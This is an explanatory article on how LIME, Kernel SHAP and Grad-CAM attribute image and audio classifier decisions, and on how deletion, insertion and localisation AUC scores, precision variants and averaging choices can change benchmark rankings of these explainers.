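# Comparing LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on Classification Benchmarks: What AUC-Style Scores Show

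## LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and the scores used to compare them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned, for instance 0.83 for "Eskimo dog" and small numbers for everything else, but it gives no reason for these scores. An explainer gives each part of an input a number for its importance to one decision of a trained classifier. The numbers for one input form an attribution map, which people usually view as a heat map laid over the picture. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which date from 2016 and 2017, are among the best-known explainers for photographs and sound.

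Two explainers applied to the same decision often disagree. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cites a study of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). People who have to pick an explainer therefore turn to benchmarks, which mostly report an AUC (area under a curve). To interpret these scores, readers need to know what each explainer computes and check how each term is defined, because the literature uses both "AUC" and "precision" for two unrelated quantities each.

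### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs no view of the classifier's insides. It submits inputs and reads off scores. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the public code does by default:

1. Cut the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that LIME treats as one feature. There are typically about 100.
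2. Make 1,000 altered copies. For each copy, toss a fair coin for every superpixel: it either stays as it is or disappears under a replacement value, by default its own mean colour.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels. Its coefficients are the attribution map, and the user usually sees the five largest positive ones.

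In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,(y_i-\beta^\top z_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $z_i$ lists which superpixels are visible in copy $i$ (1 for visible, 0 for hidden), $y_i$ is the classifier's score for that copy, $\pi_i$ is the weight, and the last term is a mild penalty on large coefficients. The weight depends only on how many superpixels are hidden. At the default setting a copy with half of them hidden counts about 0.5, against 1 for the untouched picture, and a copy with nine tenths hidden counts about 0.02.

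LIME may be less local than its name suggests. When a fair coin flip decides whether to hide each of 100 superpixels, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 hidden, so LIME studies the classifier on roughly half-covered pictures. Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that when the weights are close to equal, a superpixel's coefficient is the average score of the copies that show it minus the average score of the copies that hide it.

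The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain some decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which LIME cannot explain because the sepia tone does not belong to any particular superpixel. "LIME" in a results table also refers to a set of settings, which can vary. The 2016 paper selects a fixed number of superpixels before fitting the coefficients, while the default code fits coefficients for all superpixels at once. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, point out that the 2016 paper measures distance between the pictures, while the code measures it between the lists of 0s and 1s.

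### Kernel SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among the partners. Lloyd Shapley gave an answer in 1953. In an explainer the partners are the features and the proceeds are the class score. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in the set $S$ are visible, and $M$ for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

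$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The square bracket holds what feature $i$ adds to a picture that already shows $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features appear one by one in random order. So the Shapley value is what a feature adds on average, over all possible orders of appearance.

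An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, $2^M$ in all, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way round this. They proved that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

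where $|z|$ is the number of visible features. This is Kernel SHAP. In practice it runs on a sample of the subsets, so its output approximates the Shapley values. The formula gives infinite weight to the fully hidden and the fully visible picture, and the software turns those two cases into hard constraints: the fitted model must reproduce both scores exactly. As a result the SHAP values always add up to the difference between them. LIME's coefficients carry no such guarantee.

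LIME works almost entirely with half-covered pictures, while the Shapley weights put much less emphasis on them. With 100 features, the subsets that show a single feature have 25 times the total weight of the subsets that show fifty.

A hypothetical classifier shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose only six of an image's 100 superpixels affect the score. The score rises by 0.7 when four of them are all visible, and by 0.3 when the other two are both visible. For a group of $p$ superpixels that work only together, Garreau and Mardaoui's result gives each one about $1/2^{p-1}$ of the group's effect, while the Shapley value gives each one $1/p$. LIME assigns about 0.09 to each of the four and 0.15 to each of the pair, so it ranks the pair first. SHAP assigns 0.175 and 0.15, so it ranks the four first. Both calculations are correct, though SHAP's values add up to the whole score of 1 and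 LIME's add up to 0.65.

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the classifier's expected score given the visible features. That is hard to compute, so they allow two shortcuts, both of which replace the hidden features with other values. One treats the features as independent and averages the score over values from other examples. The other plugs in each hidden feature's average value.

SHAP also refers to a family of methods. Deep SHAP, from the same paper, passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, which is faster but requires access to the network. A table that lists "SHAP" without the version omits important information about the method used.

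### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) needs access to the classifier's internals and works only with convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the input, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. In late layers, the patterns resemble parts of objects, and the grid still records where they are. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore use the last convolutional layer and estimate how much each of its maps matters to the class.

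They run the picture through the network once, then compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every activation map $A^k$. The gradient tells how fast the score would rise if the activation in that cell rose a little. Averaging it over the $Z$ cells of a map, numbered $u=1$ to $Z$, gives that map's weight $w_k$:

$$w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_u},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,A^k\Bigr).$$

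The second formula adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero, because those cells probably belong to other classes. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In VGG, a standard image classifier, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

The averaging discards information about where on the grid the gradient was large, and Sarpong and Commey note that the resulting map can misrepresent the prediction. A later variant, HiResCAM, omits the averaging for this reason.

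| | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for each | superpixel | superpixel or other chosen feature | cell of a coarse grid |
| Work per input | 1,000 classifier runs by default | a sample of up to $2^M$ runs | one run forward, part of one backward |
| Access needed | scores only | scores only | activations and gradients |
| Evidence against the class | shown as negative numbers | shown as negative numbers | cut off at zero |
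| Replacement value | needed | needed | not needed |

LIME is much slower than Grad-CAM. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about 10 minutes to explain one picture on Google's Inception network. Hardware has since improved, but LIME still runs the model a thousand times per picture, while Grad-CAM runs it once.

The last row of the table matters most for benchmarks. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so LIME and SHAP must replace the parts they hide with something, and the replacement may hide very little. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) covered all but one segment of a picture that their classifier called an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. The probability fell to 9% when they covered the segments in black, but only to 77% when they used each segment's mean colour, LIME's default, presumably because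 the outlines were still visible. If covering a superpixel barely changes its pixels, LIME will give it a coefficient near zero however much the classifier relies on it.

### The same methods on sound

A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and energy shown as brightness. A convolutional network can classify it as it would a photograph, so Grad-CAM works on it without changes. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to machine noise and notes that the heat maps are as coarse as they are for photographs, because their resolution is limited by that of the activation maps.

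Users of LIME and Kernel SHAP have to decide what counts as a feature. Praher and colleagues explained a singing voice detector whose input was a spectrogram of 80 frequency bands by 115 time steps. They divided the frequency axis into four equal parts and the time axis into five, which gave 20 rectangular features. They ran LIME with 8,192 altered copies of the spectrogram, which was enough for stable results in their trials, although more than a million combinations of altered and unaltered rectangles are possible.

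Rectangular regions of a spectrogram fit sound rather badly. *audioLIME* (2020) notes that overlapping sounds do not hide one another the way objects in a photograph do, and that one sound may appear in several separate places on the spectrogram, as a note and its overtones do. audioLIME first separates the recording into sources, such as voice and drums, and then switches each source on and off within each time segment. The resulting explanation can be played back as audio.

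The replacement value is also hard to choose. Mishra and Benetos (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, found that explanations of a singing-voice detector changed with what they put into the hidden regions, and that the mean magnitude worked best for their model when the features were time segments. Praher and colleagues, who also worked on singing voices, got similar results with zero, the minimum and the mean. How a model was trained may also matter. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) points to SpecAugment, a common procedure that replaces strips of the spectrogram with zeros during training. A sound classifier trained this way has already processed inputs with blank strips. But for most image classifiers, a picture full of black patches is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the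 response to it may be arbitrary.

### Why there is no answer key

A classifier's predictions can be checked against the true labels of its images, but an attribution map usually has no correct answer to be checked against. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, attribute the difficulty to the absence of "perfect" attribution scores for comparison. More than one attribution can also be correct for the same decision, depending on which values replace missing features. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). If a missing feature is replaced by 0, the Shapley values are ½ and ½. If the replacement values are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, the Shapley values are 0 and 1.

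*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's own reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to people. The paper is about language models, but its terms have spread to other fields. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the paper warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations may do the most harm.

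Ribeiro and colleagues built a case of the opposite kind, in which the explanation was implausible but correct. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. When it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. The map was useful because its implausibility exposed the classifier's flaw. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw such explanations and 3 did afterwards.

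Judging maps by eye favors those that look plausible. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025), a study of birdsong, selected one test recording per class, compared the maps by eye and judged SHAP's better than LIME's. It also reported that Grad-CAM often marked the reverberation after the end of the song in one of the two classes, and called this an issue. It may be one, but the classifier may also really use the reverberation, in which case Grad-CAM marked it correctly. Looking at the maps can't show which explanation is right.

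Praher and colleagues show that a LIME explanation can look plausible without identifying what caused the prediction. They first drew shapes on spectrograms until a singing detector wrongly reported singing, and LIME marked the shapes. They then computed faint disturbances that flipped the detector's prediction, cut each disturbance into LIME's 20 rectangles, and added back only the pieces in LIME's top three. If those rectangles had been the cause, the prediction should have flipped again, but it did so in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the setting. For almost any number of rectangles, choosing those where the disturbance was strongest flipped the prediction more often than choosing LIME's.

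Even tests designed to measure faithfulness need a reference to compare explanations against. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the score changed, and compared the results with Grad-CAM's maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It is some evidence, but the agreement is weak, and covering patches is itself an explanation method whose results depend on the value used to replace the covered pixels.

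### Two quantities called AUC

One family of scores is computed from the classifier's output, without human annotation. Deletion AUC is the area under the curve of the class score as features are removed step by step, starting with those the map ranks most important. Lower is better. Insertion AUC is the area under the corresponding curve as features are restored to an empty input in the same order, and higher is better.

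For the invented classifier's six superpixels, the class score averages 0.20 over six removals in SHAP's order and 0.23 in LIME's, so SHAP does slightly better. The best possible order removes one superpixel from each group first and averages 0.05. Exact Shapley values do not produce this order because they measure each feature's share of the credit, while the deletion AUC is best when the score falls fastest.

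The other family of scores measures how well the map predicts which parts lie inside a region marked by an annotator, such as the outline of a dog in an image or the time when a dog barks in a recording. Parts whose importance is above a threshold count as highlighted. The ROC curve plots the share of the region that is highlighted against the share of everything else that is highlighted, as the threshold is lowered. The area under this curve is the localisation AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen part inside the region ranks above a randomly chosen part outside it. For example, if a pixel on the dog ranks above a pixel off the dog in nine pairs out of ten, the localisation AUC is 0.9.

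So an AUC of 0.1 may be very good or very bad, depending on which score it is. Localisation AUC also has a fixed chance level of 0.5. Deletion and insertion AUC don't, so their values can be judged only by comparison with a random ranking of the same inputs' features. Once the map exists, computing localisation AUC doesn't involve the classifier, which is why Sarpong and Commey object that scores of this sort mix plausibility with faithfulness. For the wolf detector, a map that marks the snow should do well on deletion but would score below chance on localisation against an outline of the animal.

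### Two quantities called precision

The meaning of "precision" varies in the same way. In work with annotated regions, it is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the annotation. If a map highlights 1,000 pixels and 800 of them are inside the annotated dog region, precision is 0.8.

The other use comes from Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors that returns a rule instead of a map. The rule has the form "as long as these parts stay, the answer stays". *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early statement of the idea, and *MAnchors* (2025), which gives the formula, define a rule's precision as the expected share of altered inputs obeying the rule that keep the original prediction. Anchors alters one input many times, whereas tests of attribution maps usually alter many inputs once each. They keep the highlighted part of each input, hide the rest, and count how often the predicted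 class stays the same. If 72 out of 100 pictures keep their class, precision in this sense is 0.72. "Retained-input agreement" is a less confusing name for this score.

Retained-input agreement and precision against the annotation can disagree completely. If a map highlights the entire picture, hiding the rest changes nothing, so its retained-input agreement is a perfect 1.0, but its precision is only the fraction of the picture that the dog fills. A map that highlights a single pixel on the dog's nose has perfect precision, but hardly any classifier would still recognise a dog from that pixel alone.

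## Insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet

Deletion AUC and insertion AUC became standard through one comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both scores along with a new explainer, which beat LIME and Grad-CAM on them. Researchers still use both scores widely, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer directly on them.

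### Pixel flipping

The idea is older than RISE. In an early test on handwritten digits, researchers inverted the pixels that a map ranked highest, black to white or white to black, and watched the score of the correct digit fall. This is pixel flipping. A pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite, so Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, overwrote small blocks with random colours instead. They cut each image into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels and overwrote the 100 highest-ranked blocks one after another, 15.7% of the picture in all. Their score is the average drop,

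$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Bigr\rangle ,$$

where $f$ is the class score, $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ blocks have gone, $L$ is the number of blocks, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. AOPC measures the area above the curve, so higher is better. On a fixed set of images it ranks explainers exactly as the area below the curve does.

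Samek and colleagues compared three explainers on 5,040 images from each of three collections, with a random ordering as a control. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of the team had helped develop and which passes the class score backwards through the network, came first on all three. Without the control, nobody could have seen that maps made from plain gradients did worse than chance on one collection.

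### The algorithm

Petsiuk and colleagues carried the removal through to the last pixel and added a second test that runs the other way. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the picture and record the probability of its top class.
2. Set the $N$ most important remaining pixels to zero.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new probability of the same class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels remain, plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

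The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image. It then restores the original pixels $N$ at a time, most important first, until the copy is sharp.

The published algorithm does not specify a value for $N$. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes the step as one image width's worth of pixels. For the usual 224 × 224 image, this means 224 steps of 224 pixels, each 0.45% of the image. The DEEL project warns in the documentation for Xplique, its library of explainers and tests, that the number of steps and the share of the image removed may drastically change the score.

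With small steps, which of LIME's pixels go first also depends on how the software breaks ties. Each of its roughly 100 superpixels contains about 500 pixels of equal importance, and one step removes fewer than half of them. Grad-CAM has a similar problem in regions where it sets negative values to zero.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion. They argue that blurring a small region removes too little for deletion, because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings. If insertion starts from a blank canvas, the edge of the restored region may itself look like an object, so an oval patch might pass for a balloon. They add that a blurred start gives every explainer a higher insertion score. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, lend the blurred start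 some support. They found that a network's internal representations of blurred bird photographs were less far from those of ordinary photographs than its representations of masked ones were, though neither kind stayed close.

When removed pixels are set to zero, the resulting colour needs checking, because most image networks first shift and rescale the colours. A pixel set to zero is black before that step but mid-grey after it. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), which used the RISE code, describes the removed pixels as grey, while Walker and colleagues describe them as black. Other replacement values can change the ranking of explainers.

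### The published scores

RISE itself is a close relative of LIME. It draws thousands of random masks on a 7 × 7 grid, with each cell on or off at a coin toss, enlarges them with soft edges, and shifts them at random. It then runs the classifier on the picture as dimmed by each mask. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

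where $I$ is the picture, $M_i$ is the $i$th of $n$ masks, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask. In words, this is the average score of the pictures in which the pixel was visible. LIME's coefficient is roughly this average minus the average with the superpixel hidden, and when visibility is a fair coin toss the two quantities put features in the same order. So RISE and LIME differ mainly in the shape of their regions, the number of samples and the replacement value.

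The comparison used ImageNet's validation images and two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. LIME used 1,000 samples per image, while RISE used 8,000 on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16. The sliding window is a simple explainer that covers one 64 × 64 square at a time and records the drop in the network's score.

| Explainer | ResNet50 deletion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
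| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) interpret a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. On ResNet50, the same reading gives about 11% for RISE and about 12% for LIME and Grad-CAM.

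The explainers rank in the same order in all four columns, which is some evidence for that order, but several of the gaps are tiny. LIME leads Grad-CAM by 0.0015 on ResNet50 deletion and by 0.0018 on VGG16 insertion. RISE leads LIME by 0.0034 on VGG16 deletion, where RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. The other explainers have no error figures. The table also has no random ordering for comparison, so it is hard to say how good a deletion AUC of 0.12 is.

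RISE also had an advantage because it builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. LIME's default is to replace pixels with mean colours, which hide much less. If Petsiuk and colleagues kept that default, LIME's maps were based on a somewhat different change to the image from the one used in the test.

Kernel SHAP was not in the 2018 comparison. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) later included it in a run on 1,000 ImageNet images with the Xplique library. The paper proposes an explainer, HSIC, which measures how strongly the class score depends on whether each patch is visible; Sobol is an earlier explainer that also works by random masking. The ResNet50 results were:

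| Explainer | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 |
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 |

RISE still beats LIME, and by far more than before. On ResNet50, LIME's deletion AUC was 0.122 in 2018 and is 0.186 here. The change is larger on VGG16, where its deletion AUC went from 0.101 to 0.258 and its insertion AUC from 0.617 to 0.273, well behind Kernel SHAP's 0.165 and 0.393. Both papers used networks called ResNet50 and VGG16, ImageNet images and scores with the same names, but the network weights, the software and possibly LIME's settings differed. These differences evidently changed LIME's scores by much more than the gaps in the 2018 table, so a single ranking should not combine scores from different papers.

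The 2022 table also contains a reversal. Sobol beats LIME and Kernel SHAP easily on deletion and loses to both on insertion.

### How one ranking can win on deletion and lose on insertion

Take a picture with four patches, A, B, C and D, and a classifier with these class scores:

| Visible patches | Score | Visible patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | none | 0.1 |
| B, C, D | 0.4 | A | 0.3 |
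| A, C, D | 0.7 | B | 0.5 |
| C, D | 0.3 | A, B | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | A, B, C | 0.85 |

One explainer ranks the patches A, B, C, D. Deletion in this order gives the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The trapezoid rule takes the average of the two end points, adds the points in between and divides by the number of steps:

$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.9+0.1)+0.4+0.3+0.2}{4}=0.35 .$$

Another explainer ranks them B, A, C, D. The same calculation for both orders and both tests gives:

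| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion AUC | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | **0.35** | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.6125 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 | **0.6625** |

With the same classifier, image and replacement value, the order A, B, C, D scores best on deletion and the order B, A, C, D scores best on insertion.

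The curves differ only at their second point. For deletion, that point shows how much removing one patch from the complete image lowers the classifier's score, which is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. For insertion, it shows how much adding one patch to an empty image raises the score, which is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. A therefore contributes more than B when the rest of the image is present, but less when it is the only patch.

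This happens because A and B interact with C and D. When C and D become visible, A's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while B's falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In a picture of a bicycle, for example, A might be the handlebar, which contributes little until the frame is visible, and B might be a wheel, which contributes less once the other wheel is visible. A and B also interact with each other, but this cannot favour either order because each adds the same extra 0.1 when the other is present.

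Without interaction the conflict disappears. Suppose each patch $j$ adds a fixed amount $\Delta_j$ whatever else is visible. Hama and colleagues show that the best order then runs from the largest $\Delta_j$ to the smallest, and that these amounts are exactly the Shapley values. In such an additive model with $n$ patches, where $\Delta_{(k)}$ is the amount for the patch in $k$th place,

$$\text{insertion AUC}=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}\,\Delta_{(k)},\qquad \text{deletion AUC}=v(N)-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}\,\Delta_{(k)} .$$

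Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the score of the empty picture and $v(N)$ is the score of the whole picture. Both formulas contain the same sum, so they imply that a gain on one test is an equal gain on the other and that the two areas always add up to $v(\varnothing)+v(N)$. That total would be 1.0 in the example, but interaction changes the actual totals to 0.9625 and 1.0875.

This is less surprising because, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, inserting the most important features first produces the same pictures as deleting the least important first, provided both tests use the same replacement value. Insertion scores therefore depend on whether the lowest-ranked features are dispensable, and deletion scores on whether the highest-ranked features are needed. For any one order, the two tests share only the full picture and the empty one. In the RISE version, the two tests also use different replacement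 values.

*Making Sense of Dependence* suggests that maps that pick out small regions sharply score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore more secondary evidence. This fits RISE, whose maps look broad, and HSIC, whose maps look sharp. But both scores depend on a map only through the order in which it ranks the pixels, so rescaling a broad map to look sharper without changing that order leaves them unchanged.

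### EvalAttAI

The clearest clash between the two tests comes from Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*. They scored six explainers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. They used three networks: an ordinary ResNet18, a ResNet18 that had trained on noisy pictures, and a Bayesian network, which works with probability distributions over its weights. The ordinary ResNet18 gave these ranks:

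| Explainer | Deletion rank | Insertion rank |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 |
| Input × Gradient | 3 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 4 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 5 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.83, where −1 would be an exact reversal. It is −0.89 for the noise-trained network and −0.71 for the Bayesian network. Grad-CAM came first on insertion for all three networks, and last or next to last on deletion. On the ordinary network, it was the only explainer to do worse than a random ordering on deletion and the only one to do better than a random ordering on insertion.

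The set-up differs from the RISE comparison in ways that may matter. Nielsen and colleagues tracked accuracy over the 5,000 images, whereas the RISE test tracks one class's probability. They stopped after 45% of the pixels and used the mean colour as the replacement value in both tests. They also computed Grad-CAM from the first convolutional layer, although its inventors designed it for the last. Activation maps in the first layer respond only to edges and colours. The result is therefore poor evidence about Grad-CAM as most people use it, but better evidence about the two scores, because six maps per picture were enough to nearly reverse the ranking.

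Nielsen and colleagues attribute the contradiction between the scores to images with missing pixels, which the networks had never learned to process, and conclude that deletion and insertion may not be reliable measures of faithfulness. Those images may well be part of the cause. But the four-patch example produces conflicting rankings even though the classifier does not respond arbitrarily, so a contradiction alone does not show that either score is wrong.

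Their own test, EvalAttAI, adds a faint copy of the map $a$ to the picture, $x_{s+1}=x_s+0.1\,a$, repeats this several times and measures how fast accuracy falls. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad took the first two places on all three networks, and Grad-CAM came last each time. The test avoids making holes in the picture, but it seems to favour gradients by construction. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to the pixels alter the output fastest, so adding it should lower accuracy more than adding most other patterns. A LIME or SHAP map indicates what happens when a patch disappears. Adding it to the picture brightens or darkens whole patches, and there's no reason this should test whether the map is right.

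### Only the order counts

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the values in an attribution map. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this with a picture of a bird by rescaling the values of one map so that the highlighted area shrank step by step. The four resulting maps look very different but have the same deletion AUC and the same insertion AUC.

Insertion and deletion scores use only the ranking of SHAP values, which discards much of what the method offers. SHAP values add up to a fixed total, so a value of 0.4 means a contribution of 0.4 to that total. Doubling the largest value would break this property but leave both scores unchanged.

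Gomez and colleagues propose two additional scores. Deletion Correlation follows the usual deletion procedure, records how much the class score falls at each step, and correlates these falls with the importance values in the map. Insertion Correlation does the same with the rises during insertion. For a ResNet50 on photographs of 200 bird species, Deletion Correlation was 0.35 for Grad-CAM and 0.57 for RISE. Insertion Correlation was −0.12 for Grad-CAM and −0.11 for RISE, so the importance values had almost no relation to how much each region raised the class score.

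In the four-patch picture, Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation can distinguish two maps with the same deletion AUC, but they rank the maps in opposite orders, again because the patches interact. Suppose one map gives A, B, C and D the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. Both have a deletion AUC of 0.35. The falls during deletion are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so Deletion Correlation is 0.77 for the even map and above 0.99 for the peaked one. The rises during insertion are 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, so Insertion Correlation is 0.55 for the even map and 0.05 for the peaked one.

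Walker and colleagues answer the same problem with Magnitude Aligned Scoring. At each step $k$ they compare the class score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the map's total importance used so far:

$$\mathrm{DR}_k=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}|A_i|}{\sum_i|A_i|},\qquad \mathrm{AP}_k=|\mathrm{MR}_k-\mathrm{DR}_k| ,$$

where $A_i$ is the importance of the $i$th group of pixels, $\mathrm{MR}_k$ is the rescaled class score and $\mathrm{AP}_k$ is a penalty. (For deletion, the share still left takes the place of the share used.) The new insertion score subtracts the average penalty from the area, and the new deletion score adds it. So if the top tenth of the pixels brings back 80% of the score, it should also hold about 80% of the importance.

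In one example, two maps for a photograph of a warplane differ mainly in background noise. The noisier map has the higher insertion area, 0.992 against 0.975. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 reverses the order, giving 0.809 for the noisier map and 0.908 for the cleaner one.

The new scores also rank explainers more consistently from picture to picture. Walker and colleagues tested three gradient-based explainers on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet101. They measured how similar the rankings were across pictures using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.48 for RISE insertion and 0.38 for RISE deletion, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for the new versions. More consistent rankings aren't necessarily more accurate, because a score that simply rewarded maps with few bright pixels would also give nearly the same ranking on every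 picture.

### What the average hides

A published score is an average over many pictures. Some researchers average the areas under the curves, while others average the curves and then take the area. Both methods give the same result unless someone rescales individual pictures. Averaging hides the variation between pictures. An alpha of 0.38 means that the explainer with the best average often scores worse than another on a particular picture, so it may not produce the best map for the one decision a user wants to explain.

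The average also gives more weight to pictures that the classifier is sure about, because a curve that starts at 0.9 has more room to vary than one that starts at 0.2. Suppose explainer X has deletion areas of 0.40 on a picture that starts at 0.9 and 0.05 on one that starts at 0.2, while explainer Y has 0.30 and 0.10. Y has the lower, and therefore better, average, 0.20 against 0.225. Dividing each area by its picture's starting probability before averaging gives X the better score, 0.35 against 0.42. Gomez and colleagues do something similar when they divide each curve by its maximum. Neither version is wrong, but papers seldom specify which one they use.

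In the 2018 results, insertion AUC is better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but deletion AUC is worse for all four explainers. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless write that the values are better on ResNet50, as one would expect from the better classifier. Confidence may also explain this discrepancy. If VGG16 gives its top class lower probabilities, its curves will lie lower in both tests, which improves the deletion AUC and worsens the insertion AUC whatever map one uses.

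### Probabilities or logits

The height of the curve can be a probability or a logit, the raw number a network computes for each class before the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. An online catalogue by DFKI, the German research centre for AI, lists other variants in use, including relative drops, losses and accuracy.

Measuring the curves in logits rather than probabilities can reverse a ranking. In a two-class example where the other class's logit stays at 0, one explainer's deletion curve runs through the logits 6, 1, 1 and −4, and another's through 6, 5, −2 and −4. The areas are 1.00 and 1.33 in logits, so the first explainer ranks higher, because a lower deletion score is better. In probabilities they are 0.66 and 0.54, so the second ranks higher. The softmax is almost flat near certainty, so the fall from 6 to 5 barely changes the probability,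 while the fall from 5 to −2 takes it from 99% to 12%.

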